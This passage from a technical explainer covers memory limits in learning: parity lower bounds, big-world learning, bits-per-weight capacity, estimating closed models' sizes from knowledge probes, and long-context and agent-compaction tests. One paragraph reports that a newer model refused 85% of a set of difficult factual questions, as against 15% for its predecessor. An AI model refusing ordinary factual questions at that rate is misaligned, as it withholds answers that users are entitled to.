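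For 1,000 digits, $n^2/25$ is 40,000 bits. A learner with slightly less memory than that could store the secret almost 40 times over, so it has ample room for the answer but not for the work of finding it. In Berg and colleagues' version of the theorem, such a learner needs at least $2^{n/25}$ examples, about a trillion here, while the learner with 125 kilobytes needs about a thousand.

The proof treats a learner's memory as a set of equations that the secret string must satisfy. To reach a particular set that narrows the string down a lot, the learner has to see a long series of examples that happen to fit that set, and each of these is exponentially unlikely. The chance of reaching any one such set is therefore about $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant $c > 0$. A learner can make up for this only if there are an enormous number of such sets it could reach, and telling that many apart takes a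 number of bits proportional to $n^2$. Most of Raz's proof shows that learners that store something other than equations can't do much better.

The theorem assumes that the learner receives each example only once. Neural networks are often trained on the same data more than once, and for some years the guarantee for that case was weaker. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes an earlier result for learners that go through the data twice, which showed that they need at least about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ examples if their memory is well below $n^{1.5}$ bits.

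Parity is also unusually sensitive to its input, since changing any one of the relevant digits flips the answer. Raz later extended the result to a large class of problems, but no one has shown that learning a language or recognizing faces belongs to it. Still, the theorem shows that enough data cannot always replace memory. It also has a use in cryptography. Two people who share a secret string can encrypt short messages with its parities, and an eavesdropper with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory cannot work out the string from any feasible amount of traffic.

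### Small worlds and big worlds

Most learners face more than two possibilities and have to divide their memory among them. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) extends Hellman and Cover's model to a world with $N$ possible states and a learner with $M$ memory states. The learner guesses the state of the world, receives a signal, updates its memory and guesses again, indefinitely. An ideal Bayesian learner, which keeps an exact probability for every state, would eventually identify the true one.

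Leung describes a simple rule that comes close to this when memory is plentiful. The rule arranges the memory states in a star, with one branch for each possible state of the world. A signal that supports the learner's current guess moves the learner outward along the branch, and a signal against the guess sometimes moves it back towards the centre. Each branch has about $M/N$ steps, and the learner's loss shrinks at least exponentially as the branches get longer.

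This rule works because it stores a running judgment and discards the signals. A learner that remembers its most recent signals and goes with the majority wastes most of its memory. In the coin problem, it would have to store 13 tosses to match the 22.9% error of the best four-state program. That takes 8,192 memory states, or 13 bits instead of two.

Leung's main theorem covers what happens as $N$ and $M$ both grow. In what Leung calls a small world, memory grows faster than the number of possibilities, so that $N$ is roughly $M^h$ with $h$ below 1, and the loss goes to zero. In a big world, where $h$ is 1 or more, nearly every possible guess is one the learner makes only a negligible share of the time, whatever the truth is. If no small group of possibilities has much of the prior probability, the learner ends up wrong almost always. If a single possibility has half of the prior probability,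 the learner can be right half the time by always guessing it, but is wrong the rest of the time.

The theorem assumes that any two likely states of the world produce noticeably different signals, and that no single signal comes close to identifying the true state. It also measures memory by the number of states the memory can be in, which can make the requirement look larger than it is. A world made up of 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a memory of 1,100 bits has 2¹¹⁰⁰. Such a world is small by Leung's definition if the number of memory bits stays 10% above the number of facts as both increase. But the theorem allows the learner unlimited time. A parity learner with slightly more than $n$ bits of memory also succeeds eventually, by trying every string.

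A learner whose memory is too small for its world can do best by ignoring some possibilities altogether. Suppose a machine has one of three equally likely faults, and a program with three memory states has to identify it. Each fault has its own signal, but produces it only 1.5 times as often as either of the other two signals. If the program gives each fault a memory state and guesses the fault that matches the latest signal, it is right 42.9% of the time. If it uses all three states to tell the first two faults apart and never guesses the third, it is right 69.2% of the time when one of those two is present and always wrong when the third is, which makes it right 46.2% of the time overall.

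The second program is better overall, but it can never identify the third fault. When that fault is present, its signal has no effect on the program, which keeps naming one of the other two. If signals are more than three times as likely under their own fault, the program does better by tracking all three.

Leung shows that the best learner with limited memory ignores possibilities that are sufficiently unlikely, unimportant or hard to distinguish from another. For any memory size, there are environments where ignoring some possibilities is the best policy, though this isn't true of every big world. In any fixed environment, a learner with enough memory ignores nothing. Two learners who start with the same beliefs and see the same endless series of signals can disagree forever because one has more memory. So when two models of different sizes give different answers, the reason may not be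 their training data.

### Learning without ever finishing

Leung's learner faces a world whose state never changes, and it commits to one updating rule at the start. Under the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, an agent much smaller than its world should instead keep replacing its approximate solution with one that suits its recent experience, because it may lack the capacity for the best permanent solution.

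Suppose a shop sells 100 umbrellas a day for half of every year and 200 a day for the other half, and its forecasting program can store only one number. If the program always predicts 150, it is wrong by 50 every day. If it stores each day's sales and predicts the same for the next day, it is wrong by 100 on two days a year and right on all the others. A program with room for a calendar could learn the yearly pattern once and stop learning. The smaller program can't store that pattern, so it has to treat each switch in sales as a new change and keep updating its number, even though the pattern itself stays the same.

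In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) turn this into mathematics with an explicit limit on memory. At each moment the agent has an internal state $U_t$, which it computes from its previous state and the latest observation. The limit is

$$I(H_t; U_t) \le c$$

where $H_t$ is everything observed so far and $I$ measures how much information the internal state carries about it. The agent's error is the average Kullback-Leibler penalty for predicting from $U_t$ instead of the full history.

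Kumar and colleagues divide this error into two parts. Forgetting is losing information that the agent would have needed later. Implasticity is failing to take in useful information from a new observation. The umbrella program that always predicts 150 has nothing left to forget, so all of its error is implasticity. With a limited memory, reducing one part can increase the other.

Kumar and colleagues want test environments to meet two conditions. The best agent of any finite size should never stop learning, and its error should fall in proportion to $1/c^k$ for some positive $k$, where $c$ is the agent's capacity, so that extra capacity always brings a substantial improvement. They admit that some environments fail the first condition. If all of the past is equally informative about the future, replacing an old memory with a new one gains nothing, and the best small agent can stop learning.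 They say that such environments do not reflect reality, but they do not measure how common these environments are.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object to setting the limit by hand. They argue that an information limit is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases, and that explicit limits make scaling up an agent's capacity less effective. They instead place the agent inside its environment. One of their examples is the Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including an agent, and the agent occupies a finite number of cells, so the grid is always larger than the agent. They prove that, under suitable conditions, such an agent is in the same position as one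 facing a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states.

Kumar's agent has a score that depends on predicting the outside world. The embedded agent has a different goal, which Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity:

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, first from nothing and then with the past available. An agent that outputs only zeros has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that outputs 1,000 random digits also has almost none, because the past doesn't help predict them. An agent that repeats 1,000 random digits from its past scores about 1,000 bits, because producing them from nothing takes a long program and copying them takes a short one. High interactivity therefore requires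 behaviour that is complex but learnable from experience.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments instead measure the difference in error between a predictor that has stopped learning and an identical one that continues. The agent tries to make this difference as large as possible. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost directly from the measure, because once learning stops, the two predictors are the same and the score is zero. The theorem shows that this task requires continual learning, but not how many real tasks do.

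In the experiment, the agent observes only its own past actions. Its predictor is linear, and a deep network chooses the actions. When the network used ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. A deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, sustained its interactivity by producing a wave that kept changing shape. Adding layers to this network helped a lot, while widening it helped slightly.

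Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, the known tendency of nonlinear networks to learn less well as training continues. The result fits that explanation, but a task with no outside world is a narrow test. The linear predictor may also give linear networks an advantage, since the agent scores only for behaviour that the predictor can predict. Linear networks cannot do most of what people use deep learning for, so the finding is more useful as evidence of a weakness in current training methods than as a reason to use linear networks.

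### Whether larger models will outgrow the world

One objection to the big world hypothesis is that engineers keep building larger models. The physical world will always be bigger than any agent inside it, but few tasks depend on all of it. A mail sorter, for example, has to recognize ten digits in a limited number of handwriting styles. Once its network can represent all of these styles, it can stop learning until people start to write differently. Leung's theorem supports the objection for tasks like this, because when the number of possibilities is fixed, enough memory brings the learner arbitrarily close to the ideal. Kumar and colleagues also concede that agents can outgrow many existing tests of continual learning.

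The objection is weaker when the environment contains other agents that also grow. A bank can double the size of its fraud detector, but criminals can use larger models too, which gives the detector more kinds of fraud to recognize. The embedded model describes this better than a fixed limit does, because each agent is part of the others' environment.

The hypothesis concerns cases like the umbrella shop, where the agent has already seen everything it needs but lacks the capacity to keep it. A model that names outdated chief executives because of its training cutoff lacks recent information, which more capacity would not supply, so its need for new information does not show that its world is big.

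An evaluator can partly distinguish these cases by training models of several sizes and comparing their errors. In the coin problem, going from three bits of memory to six cuts the minimum error from 5.5% to less than one in 100 billion. In an environment where error is proportional to $1/c$, the same doubling only halves the error. Kumar and colleagues took this slower pattern from research on large language models, whose prediction error has fallen roughly as a power of their size and training computation. Over the range researchers measured, predicting text therefore behaved like a big world. If the error hardly falls, the input may be missing information, so it makes sense to check the sensors before paying for a larger model.

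## Estimating how many facts a model's weights can hold

A person's name gives no clue to their telephone number, so a model that gives the number without looking it up must hold it in its weights. Telephone numbers are unstructured facts, which nobody can infer from other facts. To estimate whether a set of such facts fits in a model, an evaluator multiplies the number of weights by the bits each can hold and compares the result with the number of bits the facts need.

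Suppose a company wants a model to store a directory of 300 million ten-digit numbers. At 33.2 bits each, the directory takes about 10 billion bits. If each weight holds 2 bits, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, so the directory fits. A model with 1 billion weights could hold only a fifth of it. But experimental estimates range from 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight, and at 0.8 even the larger model is too small.

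### Measuring capacity with random data

A model that completes a sentence correctly may have memorized the sentence, or it may have predicted the ending from general patterns in the language. To measure memorization alone, researchers train models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. Any better-than-chance prediction of that data must then come from what the model has stored.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and a whole sequence carried 704. After training, they checked what probability the model gave each correct token. If the model gives a token a 50% chance, someone using the model's predictions needs only 1 more bit to identify it, so the model has stored the other 10. Adding up the stored bits over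 the whole dataset gives the total the model has memorized.

As the datasets grew, the number of bits the models stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Models whose weights each took up 16 bits of memory stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight, and the researchers estimated the capacity of this type of model at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the memory for each weight to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that would store the most.

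The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random data, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity and only then began to learn more general patterns.

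Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used random facts instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people and wrote a short biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so specifying it takes 16.0 bits. The university was one of 300, which takes 8.2 bits. The city of work added no bits because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters. In total, each biography contained 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

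Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight once they had seen each fact 1,000 times. A model with 100 million weights could therefore hold about 4 million of these biographies.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per weight. Its models had to memorize a random label for each random string of four tokens. Each label was one of 115 possibilities and so carried 6.8 bits.

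### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap probably comes from how many times the models were trained on the same data. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a model with a dataset of 36,000 sequences was trained on each one about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li used 1,000 exposures per fact, and when they used only 100, capacity fell to 1 bit per weight.

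Song and Ye allowed up to 5,000 passes but used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Both techniques discourage memorization, but Song and Ye wanted to compare how fast a model memorizes with how fast it learns arithmetic under the same settings, and they say their figure is not an upper limit for the design. Their networks were also tiny, with about 5,600 to 20,700 weights, and had only one label to learn per example, compared with 64 tokens per sequence for Morris and colleagues. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

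An evaluator should therefore use the figure from the experiment most like their own case. For facts in ordinary sentences, that is Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, which is best treated as a ceiling. Their estimate that 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks assumes that the model sees every fact often enough to learn it, and they did not measure how much knowledge those texts contain.

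The model's capacity shrinks under worse training conditions. If each number in the directory appears only 100 times during training, its 7 billion weights hold 7 billion bits, too few to store the directory.

Junk text in the training data can also reduce how many facts a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. With 100 exposures to each fact, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. If the same factor applied to the directory, the model would learn about 10 million of the 300 million numbers. With 1,000 exposures, the capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special marker before every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A website's name at the top of each page could serve as this marker.

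Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, storing weights in 8 bits did not reduce the model's capacity, but storing them in 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. The directory would fit in the original model but not in the 4-bit copy, even if every number had appeared 1,000 times in training.

### The minimum error when facts do not fit

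A model with too little room for its facts can still answer questions about them, but it will get some wrong. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate the lowest possible error. In their setup there are $N$ questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers, and no answer gives any information about another. The learner sees the answers to $M$ of the questions, keeps $B$ bits of memory, and then answers a question drawn at random from all $N$.

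If the learner has never seen the question, it can only guess, and it is wrong with probability $1 - 1/K$.

For questions it has seen, the minimum error comes from the rate-distortion function, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1959. It gives the fewest bits per answer that allow a learner to reproduce a long list of answers with a proportion $D$ of them wrong:

$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h_2(D) - D \log_2 (K-1)$$

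Here $h_2(D)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $D$. Perfect recall takes $\log_2 K$ bits per answer. A learner that tolerates an error rate of $D$ saves $h_2(D)$ bits by not recording which answers are wrong, and $D \log_2(K-1)$ bits by not recording what they should have been.

A memory of $B$ bits cannot carry more than $B$ bits of information about the $M$ answers, or $B/M$ bits per answer. The error on seen questions therefore can't be lower than the value of $D$ at which $R_K(D)$ equals $B/M$. Wang and colleagues write this value as $\delta^{\star}(B/M)$. It is zero if $B/M$ is at least $\log_2 K$. Weighting the two kinds of question by how often they come up gives the minimum for the total error $\mathcal{E}$:

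$$\mathcal{E} \ge \frac{M\,\delta^{\star}(B/M) + (N-M)(1-1/K)}{N}$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 questions with 10 possible answers each, and a learner with 500 bits of memory sees the answers to 500 of them. It has 1 bit for each answer but needs 3.32 to store one exactly. Setting $R_{10}(D) = 1$ gives $D = 0.423$, so the learner is wrong on at least 42.3% of the questions it has seen. It is wrong on 90% of the others, so its error rate over all 1,000 questions is at least 66.1%.

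Storing 150 answers exactly and guessing the other 350 uses the 500 bits but gets 63% of the seen questions wrong. The learner could approach 42.3% by choosing from 2⁵⁰⁰ answer sheets filled in at random beforehand. A typical sheet agrees with 50 of the 500 seen answers, but the best of so many agrees with about 288. The learner keeps only the number of that sheet, which takes 500 bits. The 212 wrong answers on the sheet look just like the right ones, a problem discussed in "Predicting where limits produce confident errors".

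In Wang and colleagues' model, spreading the memory over every fact in this way always gives the lowest average error. But storing 150 answers exactly is better if the learner knows which 150 it has and may abstain on the rest.

Wang and colleagues assume that the learner can tell which questions it has seen without using any of its memory. They also propose a higher minimum error for a learner that has to store a list of those questions. In the example, the list would take about 995 bits, leaving no room for answers, and the second formula puts the total error at 90%. That figure can't be right, because each answer sheet can cover all 1,000 questions. The learner can read off an answer without checking whether it has seen the question, and its error stays close to 66%. It needs the list only if it has to say "I don't know" to questions it hasn't seen.

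The formula also shows that total accuracy can improve while recall gets worse. With 5,000 questions, 10 possible answers to each and 160 bits of memory, a learner that has seen the answers to 50 questions gets at least 1.1% of those wrong, and at least 89.1% of all questions. If it has seen 2,000 answers, the minimum error on those questions rises to 78.7%, while the minimum error on all questions falls to 85.5%. Someone who asked only about the original 50 facts would find the learner much worse.

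### Adding facts to real models

Wang and colleagues also tested whether real language models recall facts less reliably as they learn more of them. They trained existing models on made-up names, each paired with a random digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, known as an adapter. A setting called the rank determines how many weights the adapter has.

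The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with about 8 billion weights, was wrong about facts it had seen. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Error rates rose with the number of facts at every rank, and larger adapters handled more facts. Three larger models showed the same pattern at rank 16, with error rates between 29% and 43% on 8,192 facts. One of them was a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. After training on 2,048 facts, it was wrong on 5.2% of questions that closely matched the training sentences and on 19.6% of paraphrased ones. It was wrong about 90% of the time on names it had never seen.

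Wang and colleagues warn that rank is only a proxy for bits, and a calculation shows that it is a loose one. Storing 28,672 random digits takes only about 95,000 bits. Given Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, the rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights. At Song and Ye's low figure of 0.785 bits per weight, it could hold 2.4 million bits, 25 times what the digits need, yet it did barely better than guessing.

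The adapters were therefore probably far from full. Short training is a likelier cause of the errors, since Qwen3-8B was trained on each fact only 20 times (two sentences on each of ten passes), compared with 1,000 times in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Larger adapters may have done better because they learn faster. Song and Ye found that larger models need fewer passes to memorize the same data. The adapter experiments are good evidence that a model can be trained on a fact and still get it wrong, and that this happens more often when it has more facts to learn, but they are weak evidence that the cause is a lack of storage capacity.

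### How structure saves memory

Many facts depend on each other. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's employer determines which city they work in, so a model needs to store each company's headquarters only once. Wang and colleagues extend their formula to cases where one stored fact answers $c$ different questions. The $M$ facts then cover $cM$ questions, but the learner still has $B/M$ bits for each fact.

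In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that the 500 seen questions come in groups of ten, and that one fact answers all the questions in each group. The learner then needs to store only 50 facts, which takes 166 of its 500 bits. Its error on seen questions falls from 42.3% to zero, and its total error falls to 45%, all of it from unseen questions.

An evaluator should therefore count independent facts rather than questions, since there can be far more questions than independent facts. A table of 10,000 train departures might come from a few hundred rules about which trains run at which intervals. A list of 10,000 passwords has no such rules, so a model must store every one.

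However, a model may not take full advantage of structure. Wang and colleagues compared 8,192 questions with unrelated answers to 8,192 questions whose answers followed from 820 facts. Structure reduced the error from 44.7% to 9.1%. With 28,672 questions, it reduced the error from 86.6% to 56.3%. In theory, only the number of independent facts should matter, so the larger structured set, with 2,868 facts, should have had a lower error than the set of 8,192 unrelated facts. Its error was higher, at 56.3% compared with 44.7%, so the model saved much less memory than the theory allows.

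### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

Companies that sell access to their models often keep the number of weights secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates this number from what a model knows. The test has 1,311 questions, ranging from well-known facts to obscure ones such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Li gave it to 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then estimates a closed model's size as that of an open model expected to get the same score.

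The method uses a test score instead of counting bits. The score is informative only if the questions are a fair sample of the huge number of facts a model might have learned. At about 9 bits per answer, the test contains only about 12,000 bits, so a very small model could memorize it if the questions leaked into its training data.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of 2. A few were much further off, such as the estimate of 18 billion weights for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

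Another of Li's findings supports the idea that weights limit factual knowledge. Some models divide their weights among many "experts" and use only a few of these for each token. Li found that the total number of weights predicted such a model's score better than the number used per token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity although it used 8.8% of its weights at once.

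Li also found no clear improvement over time in recall of obscure facts among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, after accounting for size. Over the same period, reasoning test scores for models of a given size rose quickly. Better training methods can apparently fit more skill into the same number of weights, but not noticeably more obscure facts.

A change of one percentage point in a model's score changes its estimated size by about 16%. Refusals can seriously distort the estimate, because the test counts them as a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of one set of difficult questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, which would make the newer model look more than 20 times smaller. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

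The estimates also depend on how the test treats wrong answers. Li's first version subtracted points for them and gave an estimate of about 10.3 trillion weights for GPT-5.5 Pro. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code did not score answers as the paper described, and their corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li then dropped the penalty and revised the estimate to 5.3 trillion. Only two sizes of open model with a trillion weights or more anchor the upper end of the scale, so there is little evidence for which figure is closest.

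A model's knowledge also depends on its training data. For well-known institutions and places, the models Li tested gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, probably because texts mention the name far more often. A reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post suggested that developers may stop training on very obscure facts because other data is more useful to them. In that case, this test would underestimate how many weights future models have.

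## Testing how much of its context a model can use

A model whose weights are too small to store a telephone directory can still look up a number if the directory is in its context, the text it can consult while producing an answer. Developers advertise context limits of about a million tokens for several 2026 models. The amount of context a model can use reliably can be much smaller, and it depends on the task.

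### Keeping every token or compressing the past

Attention in a transformer works like a lookup. For each token it reads, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it computes a third list, the query, compares it with every stored key, and averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight. The model keeps every key and value, so the memory it uses and the work for each new token both grow with the length of the text. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

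Recurrent and state-space models instead keep a state of fixed size. Each token updates the state, and the model produces its output from the state alone. Processing each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but new information has to share the state with old information.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove by counting that a fixed state cannot copy an arbitrarily long input. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible settings, while a vocabulary of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ different strings of length $L$. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. For a random string, the chance of a correct copy is therefore at most

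$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

A state made of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state can store 2,050 random tokens. If the text is one token longer, the chance of copying it all correctly is at most 1 in 42,000. Extra weights would not help, because they do not store the text the model is reading. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so the same state could store more of it. A model that reads the question before the text can also store only the part it needs.

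A transformer can copy much longer strings by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and repeating the token that came next. This method fails only if the same few tokens occur twice. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million weights, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model to learn to copy 300-letter strings. In another test, they trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and gave them longer ones to copy. The transformers' accuracy fell gradually, but the accuracy of Mamba, a state-space model, dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings passed 50 letters. Ten 32-bit numbers could hold 60 random letters, so Mamba probably failed there because of what it had learned rather than the size of its state.

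Pretrained Mamba models were worse than transformers of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book in their context, even though they predicted ordinary text better. Because a good average prediction score can hide this weakness, anyone choosing a model for lookups should test lookups directly.

### Why attention weakens in long texts

A transformer still has every token available, so the counting argument cannot explain its failures. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that usable context grows more slowly than advertised context. Two of the causes they give are that training includes few examples of the most distant positions and that tokens compete for attention.

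The competition arises because the attention weights must add up to 1. If one token's match score is higher than that of each of $N$ others by a margin $s$, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + N}$$

With a margin of 10, the token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 others but only 18% among 100,000, where reaching 96% would require a margin of 14.6. A model has many attention units and can learn larger margins, so these figures are not fixed limits. But the formula shows why similar text can do more harm than irrelevant text. At a margin of 10, a single distractor that matches the query as well as the right passage takes as much attention as 22,000 ordinary tokens.

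### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a hotel wants a model to answer questions about its logbook. One entry reads "Mr Osei in room 12 is vegan", and the rest are about laundry and deliveries. The evaluator first asks "Who is vegan?" with only that entry in the context, to check that the model can do the task. The evaluator then asks again without the entry, to measure how often the model is right by guessing or from facts in its weights.

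To test length, the evaluator adds laundry entries before the evidence, so the evidence stays close to the question. If accuracy falls, the amount of text is the cause. To test position, they keep the length fixed and move the evidence from the start of the logbook to the end. To test distractors, they replace laundry entries with equally long notes about other guests' diets. Any further drop in accuracy shows that the model confuses similar entries.

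The wording of the question matters too. "Who couldn't eat the cheese omelette?" shares no useful words with the entry about Mr Osei. If the model can answer "Who is vegan?" from both a short and a long logbook, but can answer the omelette question only from the short one, then its success with the long logbook depended on matching words.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the model must also cite evidence from texts of 10,000 to a million characters. In one version, the text includes a statement that contradicts general knowledge, which helps show whether the model relied on the text or its weights.

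Each condition needs enough questions. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a dip of 5 points could easily be chance.

### Which failures have gone and which remain

The best-known early finding was that a model's accuracy depends on where the answer appears in its context. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. Models did best when the right passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 88.3% of the time with only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages. When the right passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30, the model did worse than with no passages.

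Liu and colleagues also asked models to find the value paired with a random key. With 300 pairs, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was right only 45.6% of the time when the correct pair was in the worst position. Putting the question before the data as well as after it raised this to 100%. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so when the question comes only at the end, it cannot affect how they process the data. Repeating the question made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

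By late 2024, some models no longer had these problems. In *Needle Threading* (2024), GPT-4o found single values perfectly at every length and position, although most other models still got worse as the text grew. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions whose answers could be anywhere in the text, which largely removed its weakness in the middle. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models favoured the most recent text and often recalled the middle better than the start. Evaluators should therefore measure the effect of position for each model rather than assume the middle is worst.

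Most of these tests let models match words in the question with words in the text. *NOLIMA* (2025) removed that help, so models had to use general knowledge to connect the question to the evidence. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The benchmark defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. For GPT-4o the cutoff is 84.4%, so its effective length was below 32,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the 128,000 it accepted.

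Effective length depends on the task as well as the model. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 36.7% on the same benchmark at 4,000 tokens, 32.9% at 8,000 and 27.2% at 16,000. On an easier question-answering task, it scored 86.4% at 4,000 tokens, 77.0% at 32,000 and 71.4% at 64,000. With the 4,000-token score as the baseline, the 85% rule gives an effective length of 8,000 tokens on the harder task and 32,000 on the easier one. Adjusting the model's position encoding based on the question raised its score on the harder task at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%, so at least some of its errors were failures to use information it had.

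A longer context can also hurt a model's performance even when the model finds the evidence, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) states. *Slipstream* (2026) cites losses of 13.9% to 85% from that paper.

Newer models may do much better than GPT-4o or a small Qwen model. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 long jobs such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program. Both models accept about a million tokens. Their scores hardly changed when the limit on how much they worked with before summarizing rose from 160,000 tokens to 380,000. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few tasks, in which the models could reread their own files. It does not show that either model could find one obscure fact in a million tokens.

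### Comparison with human working memory

People tend to remember the first and last items of a list best, a pattern that Liu and colleagues compare with their own results. But human working memory is limited to about four items, not to a fixed amount of information, because a person can group many letters into one familiar word. A transformer that gives a wrong answer also still holds the right passage and may find it if the user repeats the question, but someone who loses a phone number from working memory usually has to look it up again. The human limit is more like that of a fixed state, and people get around it by writing notes.

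### What agents lose when they summarize

An AI agent that works for hours can also run out of context and need notes. When the context is nearly full, the software that runs the agent has a model summarize the work so far, then deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Some systems, such as *CompactionRL* (2026), also keep the latest steps word for word. Compaction leaves even a transformer with only a short record of its earlier work, and the agent can recover what the summary omits only if that information exists somewhere else.

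In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much summarizing an agent's history hurts its performance, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each run partway through, had one of twelve models summarize the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue for at most as many further actions as the original run had needed. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5.

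The effect of summarizing the context depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web searches, success fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through, because the findings existed only in the context. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, because the finished code was still on disk. Agents that continued from the code at the three-quarter point without a summary succeeded 71.9% of the time.

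Summaries probably did not cause all the failures. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row, so the agent would have failed some of the 200 tasks on a fourth attempt anyway. The action limit also ruled out any slower route. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports that on a set of tasks in simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with summaries.

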